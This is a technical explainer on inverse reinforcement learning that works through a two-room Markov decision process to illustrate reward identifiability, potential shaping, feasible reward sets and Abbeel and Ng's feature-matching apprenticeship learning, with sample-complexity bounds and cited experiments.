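# Inverse reinforcement learning from demonstrations and its generalisation guarantees

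## Demonstrations, rewards and the inverse problem

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer an agent's objective from records of its behaviour. The agent, called the expert, may be a pilot, a taxi driver or an animal. Each record, called a demonstration, lists in order the situations the expert met and the actions it took. IRL methods use these demonstrations to infer a reward function, which assigns numerical scores to situations and actions that would explain the expert's choices. A machine can then use the reward function to plan, and a researcher can study it as a description of what the expert values.

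These methods are in demand because rewards are hard to write by hand. In chess the reward is obvious (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), but nobody has a ready formula for scrambling an egg, an example that Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take from earlier work on robots. They also describe what they believe to be the largest published application, in which a model with 360 million parameters learned from Google Maps data on 110 million trips how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on the model improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an older case in which researchers inferred a helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight, then used the result to teach a remote-controlled helicopter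 advanced manoeuvres. Both applications would be of little use if the learned reward worked only on the recorded trips and flights. The problem of generalisation is how far the reward works beyond them.

### A task with two rooms

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states s, actions a, probabilities p(s′ | s, a) for the next state, a distribution over starting states, a reward r(s, a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps away has γᵗ times the weight of an immediate reward. Some analyses replace the discount with a fixed horizon T, the number of steps after which the task ends. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action.

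A very small MDP with two rooms, A and B, is enough to test most of the ideas. The agent has two actions, "stay" and "go", and "go" always takes it to the other room. Each step taken in B gives a reward of 1 and each step taken in A gives 0, whichever action the agent picks. The discount factor is 0.9. The expert starts in A, goes to B and stays there forever.

A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The expert's policy puts probability 1 on "go" in A and on "stay" in B. The value of a state is the discounted total of reward that a policy collects from there on, averaged over chance:

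Vπ(s) = Eπ[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) | s₀ = s ]

Starting in B, the expert collects discounted rewards of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which sum to 10. Starting in A, the expert receives no reward for one step and then reaches B, whose value is discounted once, so V(A) = 0.9 × 10 = 9.

The Q-function is the value of taking some action once, whatever the policy recommends, and following the policy afterwards:

Qπ(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) Vπ(s′), summed over next states s′

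Staying in A for one step gives 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Leaving B gives 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1. The advantage, Advπ(s, a) = Qπ(s, a) − Vπ(s), is the gain or loss from a single deviation. Both deviations have an advantage of −0.9. Since no action has a positive advantage, the expert's policy is optimal, and its values are the optimal ones, written V⋆ and Q⋆.

The occupancy measure turns the same information round. It records how often, with discounting, a policy visits each state-action pair:

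ρπ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ Pπ(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

If the expert starts in A, its occupancy is 1 on "go in A" and 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 on "stay in B". Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, leaves the total at 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here, while Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, multiply by 1 − γ so that the entries add up to 1. With the unscaled version, a policy's expected return, J(π), is the sum of ρπ(s, a) r(s, a) over all state-action pairs. As Skalse points out, the policy and the dynamics determine the occupancy, and the return is then linear in the reward.

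| Room and action | Reward | Q | Advantage | Expert's occupancy from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | 8.1 | −0.9 | 0 |
| A, go | 0 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| B, stay | 1 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B, go | 1 | 9.1 | −0.9 | 0 |

Real tasks have far too many states for a table like this. The usual remedy is to describe each state-action pair by a short list of features φ(s, a) and to write the reward as a weighted sum, r(s, a) = w · φ(s, a). The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted totals of those features:

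μ(π) = Eπ[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ) ], so that J(π) = w · μ(π)

With two features in the example, "is in B" and "changes rooms", the expert's feature expectations from A are (9, 1). The weights (1, 0) recover the return of 9. If the reward also subtracted half a point for each move, the weights would be (1, −0.5) and the return would be 8.5. A learner can estimate the expert's μ without w by summing the discounted features along each demonstration and averaging the sums across demonstrations.

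### Running the problem backwards

Ordinary reinforcement learning searches, largely by trial and error, for a policy that collects as much reward as possible from its environment. In IRL, the MDP's reward is missing, and the task is to find the reward that best explains a set of demonstrations. The answer is not unique, since a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal. Each IRL method therefore needs a rule for choosing among the possible rewards.

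Behaviour cloning fits a policy to the demonstrations by supervised learning, with the state as input and the expert's action as label, and does not infer a reward. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of a car that learns to turn right at a particular intersection. The cloned policy contains the turn but nothing about the destination that was the reason for it. In the two-room example, a clone learns "go in A, stay in B", whereas an IRL learner tries to infer that the reward is in B.

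Cloning needs no access to the environment (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*), but IRL typically needs the transition probabilities or a simulator, because the learner has to work out what behaviour a candidate reward would produce before comparing that behaviour with the demonstrations. Most algorithms repeat this process, solving the MDP again each time they adjust the reward. In return, IRL lets the designer build knowledge into the reward, for instance that it depends on only a few features.

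How accurate the learned reward must be also depends on its purpose. Skalse distinguishes using IRL to aid imitation, where a wrong reward does no harm as long as the resulting behaviour is good, from using it to learn what somebody really wants, where the reward itself has to be right. A theorem that gives enough assurance for imitation may therefore be of little use for learning what somebody wants.

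### Where the question came from

Control engineers posed the inverse problem decades before machine learning researchers took it up. Bellman and Kalaba's RAND memorandum *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control* (1963) started from an optimal policy and a task's constraints and, in a few simple cases, worked back to the criteria that would lead to that policy. A year later, Kalman asked which performance indices would make a given control law optimal, and answered the question completely for linear systems with one control variable and quadratic costs. A stable controller in this setting is optimal for some quadratic cost exactly when its "return difference" has absolute value at least one at every frequency. The return difference is the difference between a unit signal injected into the feedback loop and the signal that returns after one trip around it. An engineer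 could use this condition to rule out controllers that no such cost makes optimal. In a general MDP, no policy can be ruled out this way, because every policy is optimal when the reward is zero everywhere.

Russell (1998) introduced the machine-learning version in a three-page paper, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Russell was thinking of computational models of human and animal behaviour and, according to Arora and Doshi, argued that a reward is inherently more transferable than a policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out that he also saw that the problem lacks a unique solution. Two years later, Ng and Russell published the first methods in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They characterised all the rewards that make a given policy optimal and derived three algorithms, two for a fully known policy and one for the more realistic case of a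 finite set of trajectories.

Economists had independently developed nearly the same approach. In 1987, John Rust published a method for estimating preferences from sequences of choices, extending Daniel McFadden's work on one-off choices. The field of dynamic discrete choice grew from Rust's method, and Rawat and Rust show that the field's equations closely match those of much current IRL.

### Three models of the expert

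To get from behaviour to reward, a learner has to assume some relation between them. Three assumptions cover most of the literature:

- An optimal expert follows a policy that maximises expected return, J(π).
- A soft-optimal expert maximises expected return plus a bonus of α times the entropy of the action probabilities at each step, a measure of how evenly the expert spreads them.
- A Boltzmann expert picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q⋆(s, a)/α), where Q⋆ comes from the ordinary problem without any bonus.

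The number α is a temperature, and a higher α makes the expert's choices more random. A soft-optimal expert's choices also follow an exponential rule, but with a "soft" Q-function that includes future entropy bonuses. In the two-room example, both kinds of expert choose with the same probabilities, because both rooms offer the same two next rooms and the bonuses cancel. Either expert takes the better action with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.9), about 71 per cent, at α = 1, and with probability 99.99 per cent at α = 0.1. The two models give different probabilities in tasks where some states leave more good options open than others.

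It is doubtful that people like randomness for its own sake, as Rawat and Rust note. Economists interpret the same formula as describing people who always choose the best option, but who act partly on passing considerations that the observer cannot see. If those considerations follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the choices look to the observer exactly like those of a soft-optimal expert.

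Even if the expert is optimal, the demonstrations constrain the policy only in the states the expert visits. An expert who always starts in B and stays there earns the maximum return regardless of what they would have done in A.

### Three ways to generalise

Any assessment of how well learning carries over needs a measure of error. Comparing the learned reward with the true one entry by entry can overstate the error, since a reward of 2 for each step in B is wrong in half the table but leads to exactly the right behaviour. Counting the states where the learner's action differs from the expert's can understate it. A learner who stays put in both rooms agrees with the expert in B, one room out of two, but earns 0 from A where the expert earns 9. For such reasons Arora and Doshi use the difference in value between the expert's policy and the learned one, both under the true reward. Averaged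 over starting states, this difference is the performance gap, J(πᴱ) − J(π̂), where πᴱ is the expert's policy and π̂ the learner's.

"Generalisation" then covers three different claims.

One kind of generalisation is from a few demonstrations to the whole of the same task, including states the demonstrations missed. Suppose half of all runs start in A and half in B. Three demonstrations will all start in B one time in eight, and will then show only "stay in B". A clone with no data on A might toss a coin there at each step until it gets out. Its expected return from A would then be about 8.2 instead of 9, an average gap of 0.41 over the two starts. A learner that had inferred that B gives reward would plan its way there. Under a guarantee for this kind of generalisation, the gap stays below a given size with a given probability over the draw of n demonstrations. The n required is the sample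 complexity.

Some theorems bound a related quantity instead of the gap. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, to compare the expert's distribution over whole trajectories with the learner's. They bound how much this divergence exceeds the lowest value that any reward in the chosen class could achieve. They separately bound the error in the reward's weights, counting errors most heavily in directions that affect behaviour. For rewards linear in known features, the excess divergence and the squared weight error both shrink in proportion to 1/n. A bound on performance does not require a bound on the error in the reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their algorithm performs close to the expert under the expert's unknown reward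 even if it never recovers that reward.

A different claim, for long tasks, bounds the performance gap as a function of the horizon T. The gap's growth rate matters because small mistakes can lead the learner into states where it makes more of them. The size of the gap at one horizon is not very informative. Over 11 undiscounted steps from A, the expert earns 10, so a gap of 5 is half the expert's total reward; over 1,001 steps, the same gap is half a per cent. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report that earlier IRL bounds grew with the square of T, while theirs can avoid dependence on T altogether in favourable cases. However, their demonstrations run for the full T steps, so applying their bound to a learner trained on short runs and deployed on long ones needs a further argument.

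The most ambitious claim is that a reward learned in one environment will transfer, producing good behaviour in another with different dynamics. Suppose a rewired building swaps the effects of the two actions, so that "go" keeps the agent where it is and "stay" moves it. The clone chooses "go" in A and remains there for ever, earning 0. A planner that knows the reward is in B chooses "stay" in A, then "go" in B, and earns 9. The expert's old policy is useless as a benchmark here, so Lazzati and Metelli instead bound the gap between the best return achievable in the new environment and the learned policy's return there, both under the expert's true reward.

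Economists want transfer for much the same reason. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied too little to predict the effect of a cut from past behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then computed how the same people would behave under different taxes, which copying their current behaviour could not have shown. It concluded that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the one on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce emissions.

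Even the way a reward is written can prevent it from transferring. Suppose the expert likes arriving in B, so that the reward depends on the next state. In the original rooms, this can be rewritten without loss as a reward for choosing "go" in A and "stay" in B. After the rewiring, an agent maximising the rewritten reward chooses "go" in A forever and never arrives in B. Averaging out the next state is harmless only for one fixed set of transition probabilities, so Skalse lets rewards depend on the next state as well.

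Recent work states its transfer guarantees separately from its other guarantees. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pool data from several agents with different rewards in the same environment. They give one finite-sample guarantee for recovering the rewards and another for the policies learned from those rewards in new environments. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the environments where they observe the expert, and bound the number of demonstrations needed for transfer to any dynamics.

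## Why behaviour does not determine a unique reward

More demonstrations cannot fully solve the inverse problem, because many rewards explain the expert's behaviour equally well, even to an observer who knows the transition probabilities and the expert's action in every state. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell characterise these rewards, starting with rewards R(s) that depend only on the state.

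### The condition for an optimal policy

Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the condition from the Bellman optimality principle, under which a policy is optimal when no action in any state has a higher Q than the action the policy takes. With a state-only reward, Q(s, a) is R(s) plus γ times the average value of the next state. R(s) is the same for every action, so the comparison between actions depends only on where they lead.

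Let P_a be the matrix of transition probabilities for an agent that takes action a in every state, P_π the same matrix for an agent that follows the policy, and V the list of the policy's values. The policy is optimal exactly when P_πV ≥ P_aV, entry by entry, for every a. The values themselves satisfy V = R + γP_πV, so V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. Substituting this gives the condition:

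(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

Each row is one linear inequality on the reward, for one state and one alternative action. Any constant reward, including R = 0, satisfies them all, because every state then has the same value, so it makes no difference where an action leads.

In the two-room example, let the rewards be x in A and y in B. The expert's policy gives V(B) = 10y and V(A) = x + 9y. This policy is optimal if neither staying in A nor leaving B gives a higher value, and both conditions reduce to y ≥ x. The observer learns only that the reward in B is at least as high as the reward in A. The true reward (x, y) = (0, 1) satisfies this condition, but so do (−50, 3) and (7, 7).

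Ng and Russell called this degeneracy, and they proposed two rules for picking one reward. Their margin rule favours rewards under which the expert's action beats the next-best action by as much as possible, summed over states. Their sparsity rule favours rewards that are zero in most states, and does so by charging a penalty λ for every unit of reward, positive or negative. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the resulting linear program:

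maximise Σₛ minₐ [(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R](s) − λ Σₛ |R(s)|

subject to the optimality condition and |R(s)| ≤ R_max in every state

The minimum runs over the actions the expert does not take. Without the cap R_max, scaling up the reward could increase the margin indefinitely.

With R_max = 1, the objective in the two rooms is 2(y − x) − λ(|x| + |y|). For λ below 2 the solution is −1 in A and 1 in B, and for λ above 2 it is the zero reward. The true reward is a solution only when λ is exactly 2, where it ties with the zero reward and many others. The solution (−1, 1) leads to the right behaviour, but only because any reward with y > x does. Ng and Russell described their rules as heuristics, and there is no general reason to expect an expert's real preferences to have wide margins.

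State-only rewards can also be too restrictive. Suppose an expert paces back and forth, choosing "go" in both rooms. The condition then requires both y ≥ x and x ≥ y, so only constant rewards satisfy it. (Komanduru and Honorio describe a class of problems in which no nonzero reward makes the policy optimal, but strictly speaking the class is empty, because a nonzero constant reward always does.) A reward for changing rooms would explain the pacing, but that reward depends on the action.

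### The feasible reward set

For rewards r(s, a) that depend on actions too, the occupancy measure gives a tidier description. The occupancies that policies can achieve from a given start form a polytope, a flat-sided solid. The feasible reward set consists of all rewards under which the expert's occupancy ρᴱ earns at least as much as any other:

Σ r(s, a) [ρᴱ(s, a) − ρ(s, a)] ≥ 0 for every achievable ρ

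Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, identify this set of feasible rewards, before any normalisation, as the normal cone of the polytope at ρᴱ. It contains the directions in which no point of the polytope lies further out than ρᴱ. The set is a convex cone because adding two feasible rewards, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives another feasible reward. Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, prove that the set is still a closed convex cone when states and actions are continuous.

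Nobody has to check every achievable ρ. By linear-programming duality, a reward is feasible exactly when some function V satisfies

V(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for all s and a,

with equality wherever the expert's occupancy is positive. This doubles as a recipe for producing feasible rewards. Pick any numbers for V, set the reward of each action the expert takes to V(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′), and give every other action at most the value of the same formula for that action. Demonstrations therefore put a ceiling on the rewards of the actions the expert avoids, but no floor under them.

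For the two-room expert who starts in A, the recipe comes down to two inequalities on four numbers:

r(A, stay) ≤ 0.1 r(A, go) + 0.9 r(B, stay)

r(B, go) ≤ 1.9 r(B, stay) − 0.9 r(A, go)

The true reward satisfies each optimality condition by a margin of 0.9, the loss from a single deviation. A reward of −1,000 for leaving B would also satisfy them. An observer who interpreted that number literally would conclude that the expert dreads leaving B, when the expert only prefers to stay.

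### Sources of ambiguity

The simplest source of ambiguity is the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward doubles every return without changing the order of the returns, so we cannot infer the scale from an optimal expert's behaviour.

Adding a constant c to every reward does not change which behaviour is best in a task that never ends, because it adds the same amount, c/(1 − γ), to every return (10c in the example). In a task that the agent can end early, the same constant can change behaviour, because a bonus for every step gives the agent a reason to put off finishing.

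Potential shaping is less obvious. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced it in 1999. Take any bounded function Φ of the state, called a potential, and change the reward to

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see why the optimal policy survives, add up the extra terms along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, …:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Over n steps, the terms γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁) − γᵗΦ(sₜ) sum to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), and γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as n grows. The return of every trajectory from s₀ therefore falls by the same amount, Φ(s₀). Both Q(s, a) and V(s) fall by Φ(s), so the advantages and optimal actions don't change. In a never-ending task, adding a constant c to the reward is the special case where Φ equals −c/(1 − γ) everywhere.

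Shaping the two-room reward with the expert's own values, Φ(A) = 9 and Φ(B) = 10, gives a reward of 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9 for staying in A and 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 for going from A to B. Staying in B gives 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0, and going from B to A gives 1 + 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −0.9.

| Room and action | True reward | Linear program's choice (λ < 2) | True reward shaped with Φ = V |
|---|---|---|---|
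| A, stay | 0 | −1 | −0.9 |
| A, go | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| B, stay | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B, go | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| Loss from one wrong action | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

The shaped reward equals the table of advantages from the original problem. The best policy is still to go to B and stay there, although B no longer gives any reward. Dividing the shaped reward by 0.9 and adding 1 gives one point for "go" in A, one point for "stay" in B and nothing for the other two actions. In this environment, a reward for being in B and a reward for doing what the expert does are therefore the same up to scale, a constant and shaping. If the dynamics change, the two rewards can have different optimal policies.

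Unvisited states also create ambiguity. Suppose the expert starts in B and never leaves. A reward of 0.95 for each step spent staying in A, with the other three entries at their true values, fits this behaviour, because leaving B to collect it would be worth 9.55, while staying in B is worth 10. But an agent that starts in A and plans with this reward never leaves, since staying is worth 9.5 and going to B only 9. Demonstrations from A would have ruled this reward out, because they would have shown that the reward for staying there is at most 0.9. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises this freedom exactly. Rewards in unvisited states can vary greatly, but they can't be so large that the expert would do better by going there.

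These four sources do not account for every reward under which the expert is optimal. The reward for an action the expert avoids can also be lowered without limit, and no combination of scaling and shaping reproduces this change. If rewards may depend on the next state, Skalse and colleagues add another source, which is moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping its average the same.

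### What a noisy expert reveals

An expert who makes mistakes gives away more than one who never does. A soft-optimal expert chooses each action with probability exp[(Q(s, a) − V(s))/α], where Q and V now include the future entropy bonuses. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

An observer who knows the policy, the dynamics, γ and α knows every term on the right-hand side except V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that V can be any function of the state. For any such function v and any policy that gives every action a positive probability, exactly one reward makes that policy soft-optimal with v as its soft value.

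The proof is mostly substitution. The soft value must satisfy V(s) = α log Σₐ exp[(r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′))/α]. If we replace V with v, both here and in the formula for r, the exponent becomes log π(a | s) + v(s)/α. The probabilities sum to 1, so the right-hand side equals v(s), which means v solves the equation. Cao and colleagues then show that the equation has no other solution, so v is the soft value.

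Two rewards that produce the same soft-optimal policy can therefore differ only by u(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) u(s′) for some function u. This is potential shaping with Φ = −u, averaged over next states. Cao and colleagues also reach this conclusion by counting. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find, but the probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, and the n missing ones are the state values. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the result to continuous states and actions over a fixed horizon, where the reward is identifiable up to shaping and changes on state-action pairs that the expert visits with probability zero.

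In the two rooms at α = 1, the logarithm of the expert's odds of taking the better action (71 to 29) is 0.9, which equals the cost of a mistake. A reward of −1,000 for leaving B, with the other rewards at their true values, no longer fits, because an expert with that reward would almost never leave. Two free numbers remain, v(A) and v(B). Setting both to zero gives a reward of −0.34 for the better action in each room and −1.24 for the worse one. An expert with no foresight could follow this reward. Because v can be arbitrarily large, the feasible set is still unbounded, and Lazzati and Metelli note that this also holds for optimal and Boltzmann experts.

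The extra information depends on strong assumptions. If the observer does not know α, the reward's scale is ambiguous again, because doubling both the reward and α leaves every probability unchanged. The theorem also assumes the policy is known exactly. At α = 0.1 the expert makes a mistake about once in 8,100 choices, so an observer would need a very long record to estimate the reward lost by a mistake from its frequency.

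### Which uses tolerate the ambiguity

Skalse and colleagues work out which uses of a reward tolerate which ambiguities by grouping rewards in two ways. One grouping puts together rewards that would generate the same data, and the other puts together rewards that give the same answer in the intended use. The data are sufficient, given an unlimited supply, if rewards that share a data group always share a use group. Their results for a fixed environment and a never-ending task include the following:

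| Use of the reward | Unaffected by rescaling? | Unaffected by an added constant? | Unaffected by shaping? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an optimal policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Predicting the choices of a soft-optimal or Boltzmann expert at a known α | No | Yes | Yes |
| Computing Q-values | No | No | No |
| Comparing gambles over whole trajectories | Yes | Yes | Only if Φ is the same in every starting state |

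The linear program's choice illustrates the second row by doubling the loss from a mistake. A planner that used this reward would still go to B and stay there, but a forecast of the noisy expert at α = 1 would give the better action a probability of 86 per cent instead of 71. The shaped reward gives the right forecast but the wrong values for starting states. Under the true reward, a run by the expert is worth 10 from B and 9 from A, but under the shaped reward both are worth 0, so someone using it to choose where to start would see no reason to prefer B.

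Skalse and colleagues find that trajectories from an optimal, soft-optimal or Boltzmann expert are enough to compute optimal behaviour in the same environment from the same starting states. For optimal experts, this result assumes that the expert takes every optimal action some of the time, which Ng and Russell's condition does not assume. Under this assumption, if the expert never stays in A, staying must be strictly worse, which rules out the zero reward. If the expert might instead be breaking ties, the zero reward remains feasible, and a planner that uses it may choose any action.

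Noise can also make comparisons between trajectories more informative. If people never make mistakes, their comparisons reveal only which trajectory is better, which may not be enough to find the optimal policy when outcomes are uncertain. If their errors follow a Boltzmann model, becoming more frequent as two trajectories get closer in value, the error rates also reveal how much better one is, and unlimited comparisons are then enough to find the optimal policy.

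## Matching what the expert visits

A learner can act well without choosing among the many rewards that explain the expert's behaviour. Abbeel and Ng showed that it only needs to match the expert's feature expectations, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature. A policy with nearly the same totals has nearly the same return, whatever the true feature weights are.

### The bound and its premises

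Suppose the true reward is w⋆ · φ, and the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1. Write μᴱ for the expert's feature expectations and μ(π̂) for the learner's. Then

|J(πᴱ) − J(π̂)| = |w⋆ · (μᴱ − μ(π̂))| ≤ ‖w⋆‖ ‖μᴱ − μ(π̂)‖ ≤ ‖μᴱ − μ(π̂)‖

where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. The equality holds because returns are linear in the features. The next step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the last holds because a vector is never longer than the sum of its absolute entries. If the two sets of totals lie within ε of each other, the performance gap is at most ε.

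The argument assumes that the reward is linear in features the learner knows. The limit on the weights fixes the reward's scale. The bound does not show how to find a policy with the right totals, so Abbeel and Ng assume access to a planner, a routine that returns the best policy for any given reward. They do not assume that the expert is optimal.

In the two-room example, let the features be indicators for being in A and being in B. The expert's feature expectations from A are (1, 9). A policy that leaves A with probability 1/2 at each step and then stays in B has a discounted time of 1/(1 − 0.45) = 1.82 in A and 8.18 in B. The true weights are (0, 1), so the loss is 9 − 8.18 = 0.82, while the Euclidean bound is 1.16. The bound is loose because it also covers weights such as (−0.71, 0.71), which would produce a loss of 1.16 but whose absolute values sum to 1.41, above the limit of 1. Using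 that limit directly gives a tighter bound on the gap, equal to the largest error in any single feature, which is 0.82 here.

### Two ways to find the policy

Abbeel and Ng's max-margin method alternates between guessing a reward and planning with it:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, that give the expert the largest lead t over the best policy found so far.
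3. If t ≤ ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, plan with the reward w · φ, add the resulting policy to the list and return to step 2.

Step 2 is the same problem a support vector machine solves when it separates two groups of points by the widest possible margin. Here, the expert's point is on one side and the learner's on the other. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* therefore treats the weights as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from the learner.

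When the loop stops, for every admissible reward the list contains a policy within ε of the expert, but which policy that is depends on the reward. A person can inspect the policies and choose one, or the learner can mix them by drawing one at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average feature expectations as close as possible to the expert's.

The projection method avoids the optimisation in step 2. It keeps a single point μ̄, the feature expectations of the current mixture, and uses w = μᴱ − μ̄ as the next reward. After planning with that reward, it moves μ̄ to the point closest to μᴱ on the straight line between μ̄ and the new policy's feature expectations.

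For example, suppose the expert leaves A with probability 1/2 per step, so that μᴱ = (1.82, 8.18). A learner that starts with "never leave A" has expectations (10, 0). The weights are then (−8.18, 8.18), so the planner goes straight to B, and its expectations are (1, 9). The closest point to μᴱ on the line from (10, 0) to (1, 9) is μᴱ itself, ten elevenths of the way along. The learner therefore leaves A at once in ten runs out of eleven and stays in A forever in the other. Its average matches the expert's exactly, although the expert would almost never stay in A forever.

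*Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) gives a theorem, taken from earlier work, for converting such a mixture into one policy with the same feature expectations. The conversion averages the occupancies of the component policies, then sets each action's probability in a state to its share of that state's total. Here the averaged occupancy is 10 × 1/11 for "stay in A" and 1 × 10/11 for "go in A". These are equal, so the converted policy leaves A with probability 1/2, as the expert does.

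### Rounds and demonstrations

The projection method always makes progress because the planner could have chosen the expert's own policy. The new point therefore scores at least as high as μᴱ under w, and the line towards it must pass closer to μᴱ than μ̄ does. With k features between 0 and 1, Abbeel and Ng prove that both methods stop after at most

O( k/((1 − γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1 − γ)ε)) )

rounds. In practice the learner has to estimate μᴱ from m demonstrations. For a performance gap of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it suffices that

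m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that an average of bounded samples strays far from its mean, to each feature. The bound on the Euclidean length of the combined error is √k times the bound for a single feature, so the number of demonstrations required grows by a factor of k.

The formula depends on the discount and the accuracy only through ε(1 − γ), the error as a fraction of the largest possible return. For an error of 10 per cent and 95 per cent confidence, it gives about 1,750 demonstrations in the two rooms and about 100,000 with 64 features. These are worst-case numbers, and later analyses give tighter statistical rates.

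The earlier example of three demonstrations shows where the estimation error comes from. With half of all runs starting in each room, the expert's true feature expectations are (0.5, 9.5). The table compares the example's coin-tossing clone with a learner that matches feature expectations.

| Demonstrations that start in A | Probability | Clone's gap | Feature matcher's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 1/8 | 0.41 | 0 |
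| 1 of 3 | 3/8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 of 3 | 3/8 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 3 of 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 |

If every demonstration starts in B, the estimate is (0, 10). No policy can achieve this, because half of the learner's runs start in A. The learner comes closest by leaving A immediately, as the expert would. But if every demonstration starts in A, the estimate is (1, 9), and the learner matches it by spending more time in A than it needs to, even though the expert was in A only because its runs happened to start there. On average the clone does better here, with a gap of 0.05 against 0.125. Comparing expert and learner from the same starting states would remove the problem.

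### Gridworlds and driving styles

Abbeel and Ng tested their methods on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, in which each move had a 30 per cent chance of failing and sending the agent in a random direction. They divided the grid into 64 regions, with one feature for each, and gave each region a 10 per cent chance of carrying a positive reward. The two methods converged at similar speeds, with projection slightly ahead. The learner came close to the expert after a few demonstrations, while a clone needed far more. Policies that used the same action probabilities throughout a region never reached the expert's level, however many demonstrations they had.

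The comparison favoured the feature matcher. It had an exact planner and features that fitted the true reward perfectly, and the clone could use neither. Abbeel and Ng also scored the feature matcher by the best policy on its list, which can't be identified without the true reward.

Their driving simulator had no true reward. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, from "nice" (avoid collisions, prefer the right lane) to "nasty" (hit as many cars as possible). The learner used 15 features for lanes and distances, ran for 30 rounds and produced a list of policies, from which they chose one by inspection. The chosen policy reproduced the style qualitatively in every case. The nice driver and its imitator both spent 60 per cent of the time in the right lane. The match was rougher for the nasty driver, who spent 47 per cent of the time in the middle lane, while the imitator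 spent 32 per cent there. The weights on collisions were negative for the nice driver and positive for the nasty one, although the theory guarantees nothing about the weights.

### A game between rewards and policies

A learner that matches a bad driver's totals drives badly. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), remove this ceiling by treating the problem as a zero-sum game. A reward player chooses the weights and a policy player chooses a mixture ψ of policies. The value of the game is

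v⋆ = max over ψ of min over w of w · (μ(ψ) − μᴱ)

where the weights must be non-negative and sum to 1. Requiring non-negative weights means that the designer already knows the sign of every feature, so that more of it is never worse.

The value v⋆ cannot be negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the order of play doesn't affect it, and if the reward player moves first, the policy player can plan for the reward it sees and do at least as well as the expert. If some policy beats the expert on every feature, v⋆ is positive, and that policy earns more than the expert under every reward the designer considers possible.

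Suppose the dawdling expert's features are "minus time in A" and "time in B". The expert's totals are (−1.82, 8.18), and going straight to B gives (−1, 9). The direct policy is better by 0.82 on both features, so v⋆ = 0.82. A designer who does not know the signs can add a negated copy of each feature. The reward player can then penalise any departure from the expert's totals, so v⋆ falls to zero and the learner dawdles too. The gain therefore comes entirely from the designer's prior knowledge of the signs. If the expert had lingered because it liked A, the direct policy would have lost 0.82 of what the expert wanted.

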